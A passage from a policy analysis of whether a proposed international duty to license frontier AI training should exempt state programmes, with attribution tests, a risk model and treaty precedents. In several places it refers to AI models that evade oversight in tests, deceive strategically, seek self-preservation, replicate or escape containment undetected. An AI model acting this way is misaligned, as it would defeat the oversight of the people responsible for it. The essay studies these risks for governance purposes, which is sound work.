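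If State A claimed the project as its own, it would be directly responsible for what the model did and could no longer blame a company that it had supervised diligently. But a breach would still be hard to prove, so a confident government might accept the risk. According to the commentary, the attribution rules are also meant for the law of responsibility, not for other purposes that require defining the state. Drafters could borrow from them but would have to add their own protection against false claims.

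### Five cases

In this table, "state" means that the exemption would cover the activity, and "private" means that the duty to regulate would apply.

| Case | Lawful authority (Resolution 1540) | State organ (Article 4) | Governmental authority (Article 5) | Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model under a defence contract | State | Private | Private, unless a law gives it public powers for this work | State if the ministry directs the run; private if it only pays |
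| A military fine-tunes a company's weights | State | State | Not needed | Not needed |
| A national laboratory runs a company's model | State | State if the government operates the laboratory | Possibly state if a contractor operates it | State for work that the government orders |
| A state-owned company trains a model | State if the government authorised the run | Private, if it is a separate company | Private, unless a law gives it public powers for this work | Private, unless the state uses its ownership to direct the run |
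| A nationalised company trains a model | State if the government authorised the run | State if it becomes part of a ministry; private if the state only buys the shares | As for a state-owned company | As for a state-owned company |

The tests differ most on defence contracts. Under the 1540 wording, the contract probably supplies the state's authority, whereas Article 8 requires state instructions that relate to the specific conduct. If a ministry orders a logistics system and the company decides to train a giant model to provide it, the company is not training the model on the state's instructions, but it would be if the contract specified the training run. A government and a company that both wanted the exemption could therefore meet the Article 8 test by adding a paragraph to the contract that specifies the run.

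When soldiers fine-tune a model that a company trained, they are plainly acting for the state. A duty to regulate private developers would cover the company's training but would not apply to the model afterwards, even if the military's fine-tuning gave it a dangerous capability. The result is less clear if the company's own engineers do the fine-tuning at a military base, because they would be working under contract.

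A national laboratory can be hard to classify when a contractor runs it. Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, belongs to the government, but Triad National Security operates it under contract. Triad's staff do government work on a government site, but they are not officials, so Article 4 might not cover them. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, but that arrangement involves using a model the company had already trained.

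International law presumes that a company is separate from the state that owns it, so a state-owned developer that sells chatbots would normally count as private. Tribunals have applied this presumption unevenly. In one case in the United Nations compilation, the tribunal did not attribute a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In another, a tribunal attributed the conduct of a state-owned Egyptian hotel company to Egypt because the company was helping to privatise the tourism industry on the government's behalf, even though no law had formally given it public powers.

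The presumption is useful for loss of control because it keeps most state-owned developers under the duty. But the state that owns a developer can reverse the presumption by instructing it in writing to carry out a particular run. A nationalised company would be in the same position if the government bought its shares and changed nothing else. Anthropic would be even harder to classify if the European Union bought it, a possibility Daalder raises, because the EU is not a state.

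### Whether a licence counts as lawful authority

The UN's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* says that "non-State actor" is a broader concept than "terrorist", so a respectable company can be one. It does not settle whether a licence is a form of lawful authority.

If the argument succeeded, State A would owe the other states no further supervision of any company it had licensed. The checkpoints, the incident reports and the power to halt would all become optional. Because the definition refers to "any State", a company could even train in State A and rely on a licence from State C.

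The better rule, found in the commentary on Article 5, is that a law must specifically authorise conduct as an exercise of public authority, rather than merely permit it as part of general regulation. A licence to train AI models would not make a developer a government agent, just as a driving licence does not make a motorist one.

That answer is persuasive, but Resolution 1540 uses different words from Article 5, and there may be no court to reconcile the two wordings for the AI duty. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says a licence, permit or other regulatory approval does not make an activity that of a state. The sentence would not cover a special law that orders one named company to build a model for the nation, because such a law gives an instruction as well as permission.

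### How closely governments and developers already work together

Most publicly known military work with frontier companies involves using or adapting existing models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for national security tasks. Adapting a model for such work can involve some further training, but the contracts were not publicly presented as orders for new frontier models.

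Anthropic's work for the Pentagon ended in a dispute over how its model, Claude, could be used. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

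The courts reached different results under the two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the use of one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other by two votes to one. It held that this law required no hostile motive, and that Hegseth could reasonably worry about a model that refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

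The dispute was about the use of a finished model, but it is also good evidence of who controlled the training. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. On those facts, the Pentagon was a customer, and Anthropic would remain a private developer under Article 8.

The ruling may make that harder to say of other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use the same law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. This gives companies that want defence work a stronger reason to accept the government's terms. The more precisely a ministry dictates how a model must behave, the easier it is to argue that the company trains it under the ministry's instructions.

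The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, comes closer to state training. The order compares the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, as an opinion article in Common Dreams notes. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to use the platform to train scientific models and build research agents. This is state training, but the order does not call for a general-purpose frontier model. In late 2024, a congressional commission had gone further and recommended a Manhattan Project for general AI, which would be frontier training on any definition.

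The Department of Energy may soon have the hardware to reach the threshold of 10^27 operations. In October 2025 it announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 advanced chips at Argonne National Laboratory. At the chip speed assumed in the licence example, the machine could reach the threshold in about 116 days.

China's state-backed laboratories train large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government, released Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters and was then among the largest in the world. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since overtaken the laboratories, which are probably no longer at the frontier.

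China also has a national strategy called military-civil fusion, meant to move technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. It gives the military a way to obtain company models, but it does not by itself show that the military directs any company's training. In one known case, researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described in 2024 a military chatbot they had made by fine-tuning one of Meta's openly available Llama models. Meta, an American company, had trained the original model and had no part in the project.

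Gulf governments own some AI developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council, trained a model called Falcon 180B in 2023. The training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. That is a substantial amount, but well below the frontier and below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which develops Arabic-language models and data centres.

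Gulf money also helps finance frontier training in the United States. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has stakes in OpenAI and xAI. A carelessly written exemption for state-funded work could therefore cover part of what OpenAI does, even though MGX's stake does not make the company an Emirati state programme.

### Exempting by owner, purpose, funder or facility

The suspended run from the licence example shows how reclassification, the move from the private side to the state side, would work under each test. The run had 10^27 of its 3 × 10^27 operations left. Suppose State A's government wants the run finished but does not want to breach its duty to the other states.

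If the exemption depends on **ownership**, the company can put the model in a subsidiary and sell the government 51% of it, perhaps for one dollar, with an option to buy the shares back after training. State B might at least notice the sale in a company register. A stricter text could require the government to own and operate the whole project, which would be much harder to arrange. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to draft the administration's AI Action Plan, discusses full nationalisation in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that a government-run project could employ foreign nationals, who make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, or that taxpayers would accept the bill for the data centres. Few governments would take on these problems to keep a single training run going, so most would look for an easier way.

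One way to draw the line is by **purpose**. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The Act therefore exempts a company's purely military system, but not one it also sells to civilians.

State A's defence minister would only have to certify that the suspended model was for national security. The word "exclusively" would rule out a civilian release for now, but the company could wait and release the model later. A purpose test suits weapons better than general-purpose models, because a model that can write software and plan operations has no fixed purpose until someone uses it. The certificate would also not make the model less likely to escape.

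Negotiations on autonomous weapons show how much can depend on a word of this kind. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that most states wanted to remove "lethal" from the description of these weapons. Those states argued that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not an intrinsic characteristic, and that the word could create a loophole. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. The same states would probably defend "national security" in an AI text, and that term is much vaguer than "lethal".

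The result of a **funder** test depends on what share the government must pay. At the assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the company's whole run costs about $1.7 billion. A $200 million contract, the maximum in the Pentagon's 2025 awards, would cover 12% of it, which would be enough if any public money triggered the exemption. If the government had to pay more than half, it would need over $830 million, though it could recover much of this through discounts on later services. The drafters would also have to decide whether tax credits, cheap electricity and investments by sovereign wealth funds count as funding. If they all did, few large data centres would be entirely private.

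Under a **facility** test, the company would copy the partly trained model to a government data centre. On a machine with 100,000 chips, the last 10^27 operations would take about 116 days, compared with 39 days on the company's own 300,000 chips. The delay is a real drawback, and foreign intelligence services would have a reasonable chance of spotting the site, because a large data centre needs a visible building and a great deal of power. But State A could avoid the delay by declaring the company's data centre a defence site and putting soldiers at the gate.

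State A would have the least room to use the exemption if the text required all of these features together, covering only projects that the government owned, operated and paid for, on its own site and for its own use. The United States would probably object, since contractors operate 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. If any one feature were enough, every government could choose whichever was easiest to meet, usually the purpose test.

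However the test is worded, State A would apply it to its own projects, and State B would often see only the result. A secrecy order could hide even the result. The duty would still apply in law, because the order would not change who owned or ran the project, but the national authority could no longer tell the other parties about the run. State B could not then distinguish a lawful state programme from a private run that State A had stopped reporting.

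Reclassification could also be temporary. State A's defence ministry could finish the suspended run and return the weights to the company a year later. The model clauses require a licence only for training and further development, so the company could use or sell the finished model without the licence that the authority had suspended. The authority could still order the company to stop using the model, but it would be overruling the government that had finished training it.

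## What risk remains when state programmes are exempt

The central objection to copying Resolution 1540 for AI is that State A's defence ministry can lawfully finish the suspended run, even though the model would presumably try to evade oversight about as often in a government data centre as it did in the company's tests. The ministry might guard the model better or worse than the company did, but the exemption applies either way.

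### Why the hazard does not depend on the builder

Resolution 1540 can be useful even though it leaves states with their weapons, because the danger it addresses depends on who holds them. Nerve agent is the same chemical in an army depot as in a militia's warehouse, but the army has a chain of command and a government that other states can deter, while the militia might release the agent in a city. Taking away the militia's stock removes most of the danger of a terrorist attack, even if the army keeps its own.

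Loss of control arises from what a developer builds and how, even if nobody intends harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* breaks the danger down into eight properties of AI systems, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. None of the eight refers to the system's owner. If a ministry and a company trained the same network on the same data in the same way, they would get much the same model.

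The builder can still affect the risk indirectly, through the precautions it takes and the work it gives the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. A government that trained its own model for such work would want it to break into systems and stay there unnoticed. Those skills would also help the model escape its own test environment.

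Some expert ratings suggest that moving frontier AI development from companies to the state could greatly reduce the risk of misuse but do little about loss of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a world of lightly regulated companies with one in which the US government takes over frontier development. It rates the risk of misuse as high in the first world and low in the second, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but rates the risk of loss of control as high in both. These ratings are weak evidence, since they are two people's judgements on a three-step scale and the institute wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

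Exempting AI systems because a state builds them leaves part of the hazard in place. Older treaties cover the state programmes that Resolution 1540 leaves out, but no older treaty covers state AI programmes.

### A model of the remaining risk

A simple model shows how much the exemption could matter. Suppose developers around the world carry out N large training runs a year, and each unregulated run has a small chance p of producing a model that escapes its developer's control and does great harm. Licensing a run reduces that chance by a fraction q, but a share e of the runs is exempt.

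The licensed runs contribute N(1 − e) × p(1 − q) expected events a year, and the exempt runs contribute Ne × p. The total is:

Np[1 − q(1 − e)]

The part in square brackets is the share of the original risk that remains. If the licence removes 80% of the risk (q = 0.8) and covers every run, that share is 0.20. Exempting a tenth of the runs raises it to 0.28, and exempting four tenths raises it to 0.52.

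If there are 30 runs a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious event, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is about 26% without regulation. Requiring a licence for every run would cut that to 6%. The chance would be 8% if a tenth of the runs were exempt and 14% if four tenths were.

As the licence improves, exempt runs cause a larger share of the remaining risk. If the licence removes 80% of the risk from the runs it covers (q = 0.8) and a tenth of runs are exempt (e = 0.1), exempt runs cause just over a third of the remaining risk. If the licence removed 95%, the remaining share of the original risk would fall to 0.145, and exempt runs would cause more than two thirds of it. Even a perfect licence could not reduce the remaining share below e.

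So far the model assumes that a state programme is as dangerous as an unregulated company, which may be unfair. Let s be the fraction of the risk that the state's own safeguards remove. The remaining share becomes:

1 − q(1 − e) − se

The exemption then adds e(q − s) to the share of risk that would remain if every run needed a licence. If the state's safeguards match the licence, so that s = q, it adds nothing. The value s can be negative if haste or hazardous work makes a state run more dangerous than an unregulated company's. The table gives the remaining share of risk when q = 0.8.

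| State programme's safeguards | A tenth of runs exempt | Four tenths exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Match the licence (s = 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Remove half the risk (s = 0.5) | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Remove none of it (s = 0) | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Make runs half again as dangerous (s = −0.5) | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Nobody knows p. The review of the eight properties rates loss of control "weakly plausible", but that rating describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Aaron Scher, one of the two researchers behind the ratings above, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view in a survey of AI researchers is something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if people keep building it. Spread evenly over 300 runs, that would make p about 1 in 2,850, but the respondents were guessing about the technology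 as a whole, not a single run. The remaining share does not depend on p or N, so negotiators could compare exemptions without first agreeing on either.

A bigger weakness is that the model treats all runs as equally dangerous. Suppose one run in 30 belongs to a state and is ten times as dangerous as each of the others. It makes up 3% of the runs but 26% of the risk without regulation. The share e should therefore be a share of the risk, which is harder to estimate than a share of the runs.

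### How large the exempt share could become

The best reply to the objection is that e, state programmes' share of the risk, is tiny at present. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses how a government might safely run such a project, describes powerful AI as a product of the private sector. Belfield thinks international governance can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and the known state laboratories are well behind them. If state programmes accounted for 2% of the risk and had no safeguards, the share of risk remaining would be 0.216 instead of 0.20. A government that rejected the duty because of the exemption would then be giving up a large reduction in risk, even though the exemption made little difference to it.

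The reply holds only while the share stays small, and governments are starting to buy the necessary hardware. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for government-owned AI supercomputers and highly secure data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". At an assumed price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the building, $29.5 billion would buy 590,000 chips, almost twice as many as the company in the licence example had. The Pentagon says the machines would support the growth and deployment of AI across the government. That may not include training frontier models, but the hardware would make it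 possible.

Cost could also push frontier training towards governments. Belfield considers a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations possible by 2030. That is 200 times the threshold in the model clauses, and he writes that almost no company could afford it. Companies have so far raised the money as runs have grown, so this shift may never happen. If it did, a government that paid for a run would probably want considerable control over it.

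The Cairo Review expects the United States to avoid a sudden takeover and tighten its control in stages. The first stage is visibility, through reporting and testing. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over some training runs and releases. In the third, companies run classified development streams and depend on defence contracts. Outright nationalisation would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. Companies would stay in private hands throughout, so an exemption based on ownership would hardly expand, but one based on purpose or state direction could cover much of frontier AI development by the third stage.

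### Whether governments would be safer developers

The size of the exempt share would not matter if governments secured their systems as well as a licence would require, and there are some reasons to expect that they would. Barnett and Scher list a centralised ability to impose safeguards among the advantages of a national project, and there would be fewer developers to coordinate if work had to slow down. Some of the planning already exists, since the study of a centralised project proposes seven safety features, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

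Governments also have a selfish reason to be careful, since a model that escaped from a defence ministry would endanger that ministry first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds relatively more international agreement on avoiding a loss-of-control event than on AI safety in general. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that China's top spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens Communist Party rule. A government that fears losing power would also want to keep control of its own AI systems.

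A state programme with good security may still be bad at containment. Fences, guards and background checks keep people out, but a model that tries to escape is already inside. Barnett and Scher treat a misaligned system as a form of insider threat, which needs different defences. A sealed network would help a great deal, but a model for cyber operations or intelligence has to be connected to something outside it to be useful, and the officials who ordered the model will want to use it.

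A national project would also tend to rush, because its usual purpose is to beat a rival. In one of the failures Barnett and Scher describe, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, but a project rushes and fails at it anyway. In the licence example, the suspension cost the company millions of dollars a day. A general who believed another country was three months behind might find a suspension even harder to accept, and nobody outside the programme could impose one.

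The lack of an outside regulator is probably the biggest reason to doubt that s would match q, because a ministry would be assessing its own safety case. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has criticised a milder version of this problem, in which intelligence agencies test companies' models under classified procedures. Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, interprets Ball as saying that the line between regulator and customer can blur when agencies that large and secretive oversee AI. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). An intelligence chief in that role has to judge the dangers of models that his own agencies may want.

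There is very little public evidence for estimating s. Even *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance, leaves them out of its assessment. The exemption would cover both a slow, well-run state programme, which could plausibly do better than the licence requires, and a crash programme, which could do worse than an unregulated company.

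### The dispute over government control

A growing number of writers want governments to own frontier AI, which would put most of the risk under the exemption. Daalder wants "the state, not the corporation" to be its custodian, as with nuclear weapons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, object instead that both companies were founded to protect humanity from commercially driven AI and then gave in to the same commercial incentives.

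Daalder's nuclear comparison is a good argument against leaving AI to the market, but it does not support exempting states. By his own account, the nuclear solution combined government ownership with global regulation, and civilian nuclear work takes place under international inspection and licensing. He also writes that nuclear stability took decades to achieve and nearly failed more than once while governments controlled the weapons. If governments took over the AI companies and only private developers needed a licence, the world would have government ownership of AI without the global regulation that was also part of his nuclear solution.

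One of Daalder's readers replied that the comparison fails because AI has no chokepoint like fissile material, and copies of models are already circulating freely. This is largely true of finished models but less true of training, which still needs large numbers of chips from very few suppliers.

Besides his doubts about staff and cost, Ball objects that nationalisation would restrict the dynamism that America and its allies need to stay ahead. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the risks of politicisation and cronyism. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather the state be a referee than the main player. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW he considers "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger from AI.

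Ball opposes nationalisation, but he also rejects a licensing regime like the one for medicines. He doubts that one body could handle so wide a range of risks, expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure it, and thinks it would concentrate too much power. He prefers transparency rules, government testing for national security risks and private organisations that verify companies' safety claims. His objection about scope is weaker against a licence that covers only loss of control, but the political pressure would be just as strong, especially with a national champion's training run at stake. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. This gives him an interest in the matter, although he made the case against nationalisation before he joined.

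In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, an essay on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Ball warns against assuming that "democratic" control means government control. He reports that officials objected in principle to a private company limiting how the military uses technology. A government that takes this view is unlikely to let a company's own safety policy restrain a model once the project has become military. However, the dispute was not about containment, so it is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a containment rule.

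Most of this dispute is about power, profit and innovation, and neither side offers much evidence on whether a ministry would keep a model under better control than a company would. Neither side's view supports the exemption on safety grounds. Governments that are more careful than private developers could meet the licence's standards without much trouble, and the programmes of less careful governments need the limit most. The remaining argument for the exemption is that a government might meet the standard but refuse, on grounds of sovereignty, to prove it to foreigners.

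### Partial cover, and the work that moves to avoid it

Supporters of the duty can fairly say that partial cover is better than none. With q = 0.8, four tenths of the runs exempt (e = 0.4) and no safeguards in state programmes, the model leaves 0.52 of the original risk. Total risk would be higher than with no licence only if the average exempt run were more than 2.2 times as dangerous as an unregulated company's run. With seven tenths of the runs exempt, that threshold falls to about 1.35.

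These figures treat e, the exempt share, as fixed, but in practice the licence gives companies and governments a reason to raise it. A company whose run is suspended would like to avoid paying for idle chips, and a government that wants the model can offer it a contract that moves the run into an exempt state programme. The stricter the licence, the more both sides gain from this. Suppose regulators tighten the licence so that it removes 95% of the risk instead of 80%, and this causes the exempt share to rise from 10% to 25%. The remaining share of the risk then goes from 0.28 to just under 0.29, so the stricter licence burdens every licensed company more and slightly increases the total risk.

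Some work would stay private because researchers might leave if it moved to the state, and customers might not want to buy from a military project. The Cairo Review suggests that a Chinese laboratory could fall behind after a takeover if it lost its best people, even with privileged access to the state's computing power. Single runs are therefore more likely to move than whole companies, particularly the few runs that regulators have refused or suspended. Those runs are also the most likely to go wrong, so moving them would increase the exempt share of the risk by more than the exempt share of the runs.

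The movement could also be much larger. The study of a centralised project notes that a government project might monopolise the necessary computing power, which would effectively ban anyone else from frontier training. In that country, e would be 1, and there would be no private frontier training for the licensing law to cover.

### Secret accidents and suspicious rivals

Anthropic found its three incidents when it searched its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. If the Hugging Face failure had happened in a classified programme, Anthropic might never have looked. Secrecy about state programmes would therefore make licensed companies less safe too, because they and their regulators could not learn from the state's accidents.

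A state can hide accidents in its own military programmes, as the Soviet Union did after anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military origin until 1992. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so it had a strong reason to hide the cause. An exempt AI programme would be legal, so a state would not have that reason to hide an accident, but it would still have embarrassment and military secrecy as reasons. An escaped model might also leave less obvious traces than a cluster of anthrax deaths. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* warns that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect an incident or trace it to its source.

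The exemption also affects what rival governments believe about each other. Suppose State B's satellites find a huge data centre on one of State A's military bases. Under a treaty that covered state programmes, State B could ask for an explanation, and a refusal would look suspicious. If the treaty only required states to regulate private developers, State A could lawfully carry out a frontier training run of any size there and would not have to explain the site. State B might suspect such a run even if the machines only processed satellite images, and State A would have no agreed way to reassure it.

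Barnett and Scher expect an American national project to alarm other countries, and say it could push China to race harder or to threaten sabotage. The Cairo Review says Beijing sees closer ties between American companies and their government as evidence of containment, and safety standards as a possible way to exclude China. Both governments, in its account, then pull their own developers closer to the state. Mahmood puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months, and reports that some American policymakers want to extend it to as much as two years before they negotiate. Beijing would surely wonder whether a duty that exempts military projects was part of that plan.

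It is less clear how much this should weaken State B's restraint. In the model, each country's runs add their own risk, so licensing State B's companies prevents just as many expected events whether or not State A has a secret programme. But restraint becomes a greater strategic disadvantage, because State A may be making progress that State B cannot see. A government that takes loss of control very seriously would keep its licence strict anyway, while one that considers the risk remote would be tempted to approve doubtful safety cases.

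That second government would reduce q, the share of a licensed run's risk that the licence removes. Suppose the exempt share has grown to 40% and suspicion leads regulators everywhere to relax their standards, so that q falls from 80% to 60%. The share of the total risk that remains then rises from 52% to 64%. It would have been 20% if every run were licensed at the original standard.

### When the exemption matters little and when it defeats the purpose

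The exemption adds e(q − s) to the remaining share of risk, so negotiators could decide how large an increase they would tolerate and then calculate the largest exempt share that stays within it. Suppose they accept an increase of 0.05 over a licence that covers everything and removes 80% of the risk. If state safeguards removed 75% of the risk, any exempt share would be acceptable. The limit would be about 17% if the safeguards removed half the risk, 6% if state programmes did no better than unregulated companies, and 4% if their runs were 50% more dangerous than those companies' runs.

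The exemption adds little risk where companies still do nearly all frontier training, or where state programmes have safeguards close to the licensing standard. The risk is also lower if governments find it expensive to take over private work. Companies do seem to do nearly all frontier training today, so the duty to regulate them is worth having for the next few years, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions about military safety.

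Governments would defeat the duty's purpose if they responded by taking over the leading developers, or by adopting their most dangerous runs one at a time. A race between secret programmes would be worse, since e would rise while s fell. The duty might then cover only companies that were no longer at the frontier. A country could have an excellent licensing authority and report fully to the other parties, yet have almost no influence over the systems most likely to escape.

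Other governments would struggle to tell these situations apart. They could count private runs from State A's reports, but the duty would not require State A to report the number of state runs or describe the safeguards. They would have to estimate e from satellite images, chip sales and intelligence, and would have even less evidence for s.

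## Ways to bring state programmes under the rule at lower cost

Governments that would refuse to let inspectors into a military laboratory might still accept a lighter duty that covers it. Several older treaties exempt state activity from their main rules, then add a clause that covers some of it. The clauses below continue the illustrative text for private developers. Clauses 7 to 10 adapt treaties on aviation, shipping, space and nuclear waste, and clauses 11 and 12 are designed for AI. A state could accept any of these clauses without the others.

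7. **Due regard.** When a state makes rules for its own programmes, it shall have due regard for the risk that a model escapes control.
8. **Practicable compliance.** Each state shall ensure that its own programmes act consistently with clauses 1 to 4 so far as is reasonable and practicable, by measures that do not impair their operations.
9. **Single responsibility.** Each state is responsible for all frontier AI development under its jurisdiction, governmental or private, and shall ensure that none of it exceeds the common ceiling.
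10. **Declaration and transfer.** A state may declare that the agreement covers one of its programmes. The agreement also covers any model that passes from a state programme to a private developer.
11. **Facilities.** Each state shall register every computing facility with more than 1,000 high-end chips, whoever owns it.
12. **Warning.** Each state shall promptly notify the others when a model under its jurisdiction escapes control and could affect them, whoever built it.

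### Four clauses from older treaties

The due regard clause comes from the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Article 3 exempts military, customs and police aircraft from the convention, but requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for those aircraft. The clause has shaped routine practice. The US Defense Department, for example, tells its pilots over the high seas to follow civil procedures where practicable, and otherwise to take responsibility for staying clear of civil traffic.

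The Chicago Convention's vague duty to have regard for the safety of civil aircraft influenced pilots' manuals, but it did not stop a Soviet fighter from shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. The next year, the convention's members adopted an explicit rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, but it did not enter into force until 1998. Australia and the Netherlands needed that rule for their successful case over the Malaysian airliner destroyed above Ukraine in 2014. The council of the UN's aviation agency found Russia in breach in May 2025.

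An AI version of the rule for military aircraft would at least oblige a defence ministry to have rules on containment, but almost any rules would satisfy it. Other aircraft and ground radar can also often see military aircraft, which gives their pilots a reason to be careful. Officials running AI programmes lack that reason.

The 1973 shipping treaty MARPOL requires more. Like the law of the sea, it exempts warships but requires each member to make them act consistently with its rules as far as is reasonable and practicable. The measures a member uses must not impair the ships' operations. The navy is again likely to judge what is practicable.

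Much then depends on domestic law, as in the United States. In 1987 Congress gave the Navy five years from the date MARPOL's garbage rules took effect to comply with them, including the ban on dumping plastic at sea. The Navy could not meet that deadline, and Congress gave its surface ships until the end of 1998 to stop discharging plastic. By then the Navy had developed machines that compress and melt plastic waste into discs for storage on board. Without deadlines set by Congress, the treaty clause would probably have achieved much less.

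A military AI programme could meet much of what the licence requires. A ministry could seal its test network, monitor its models and stop at checkpoints without telling any foreigner. The weakness is that the ministry would judge its own safety case. A state could address this by creating its own security-cleared inspectorate. The United States has had something similar since 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The board cannot fine or close a site, but the energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations. An AI inspectorate with the power to halt a run would be stronger, and State A could create one without giving State B any access.

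Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 instead makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a public agency or a private body carries them out. A government therefore gains nothing under the treaty by moving a satellite from a company to a ministry. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies. It lets companies operate in space with their government's authorisation and continuing supervision.

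A related rule was tested in 1978, when the Soviet military satellite Kosmos 954 scattered debris from its nuclear reactor over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, relying mainly on the space liability convention of 1972. Military ownership did not shield the Soviet Union from the claim, and it agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. But everyone could establish whose satellite it was, which would be much harder with an escaped model.

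The AI version would remove the incentive for reclassification, because the ceiling would apply to State A's suspended run wherever it continued. Article VI requires authorisation and supervision only for non-governmental bodies, so an AI text that followed it would hold the ministry to the ceiling without requiring it to apply for a licence. That would protect secrets, but a ceiling on frontier training would restrict militaries much more than the space treaty does. Governments accepted equal responsibility under a treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon but leaves armed forces free to operate spy satellites and much else.

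The last precedent is the Joint Convention on spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste, adopted in 1997. It excludes material within military programmes unless the government declares it covered. Members report on how they manage their waste and review one another's reports about every three years. American reports have described a repository in New Mexico that takes waste from the nuclear weapons programme, so states do sometimes open defence-related sites to such review. But old waste reveals much less than an AI model under development would, and a government would be most likely to declare the AI programmes it worried about least.

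The convention also applies, without any declaration, when military material moves permanently into an exclusively civilian programme. A similar provision for AI would close one of the easiest ways around the duty, in which a ministry finishes a company's suspended run and returns the weights a year later. The company would then need a licence to use them. An AI text should drop the words "permanently" and "exclusively", because otherwise the company could avoid the rule by borrowing the model or keeping a military customer. Regulators would have a fair chance of catching a breach, because a company that suddenly had a much better model would have to show which licensed run had produced it.

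### Counting chips whoever owns them

A threshold for facilities removes the need to define a state programme. Clause 11 uses the threshold from Trager and colleagues' plan for civilian data centres but applies it to all operators, so an official could not remove a site from the register by signing a defence contract or placing the site under military guard.

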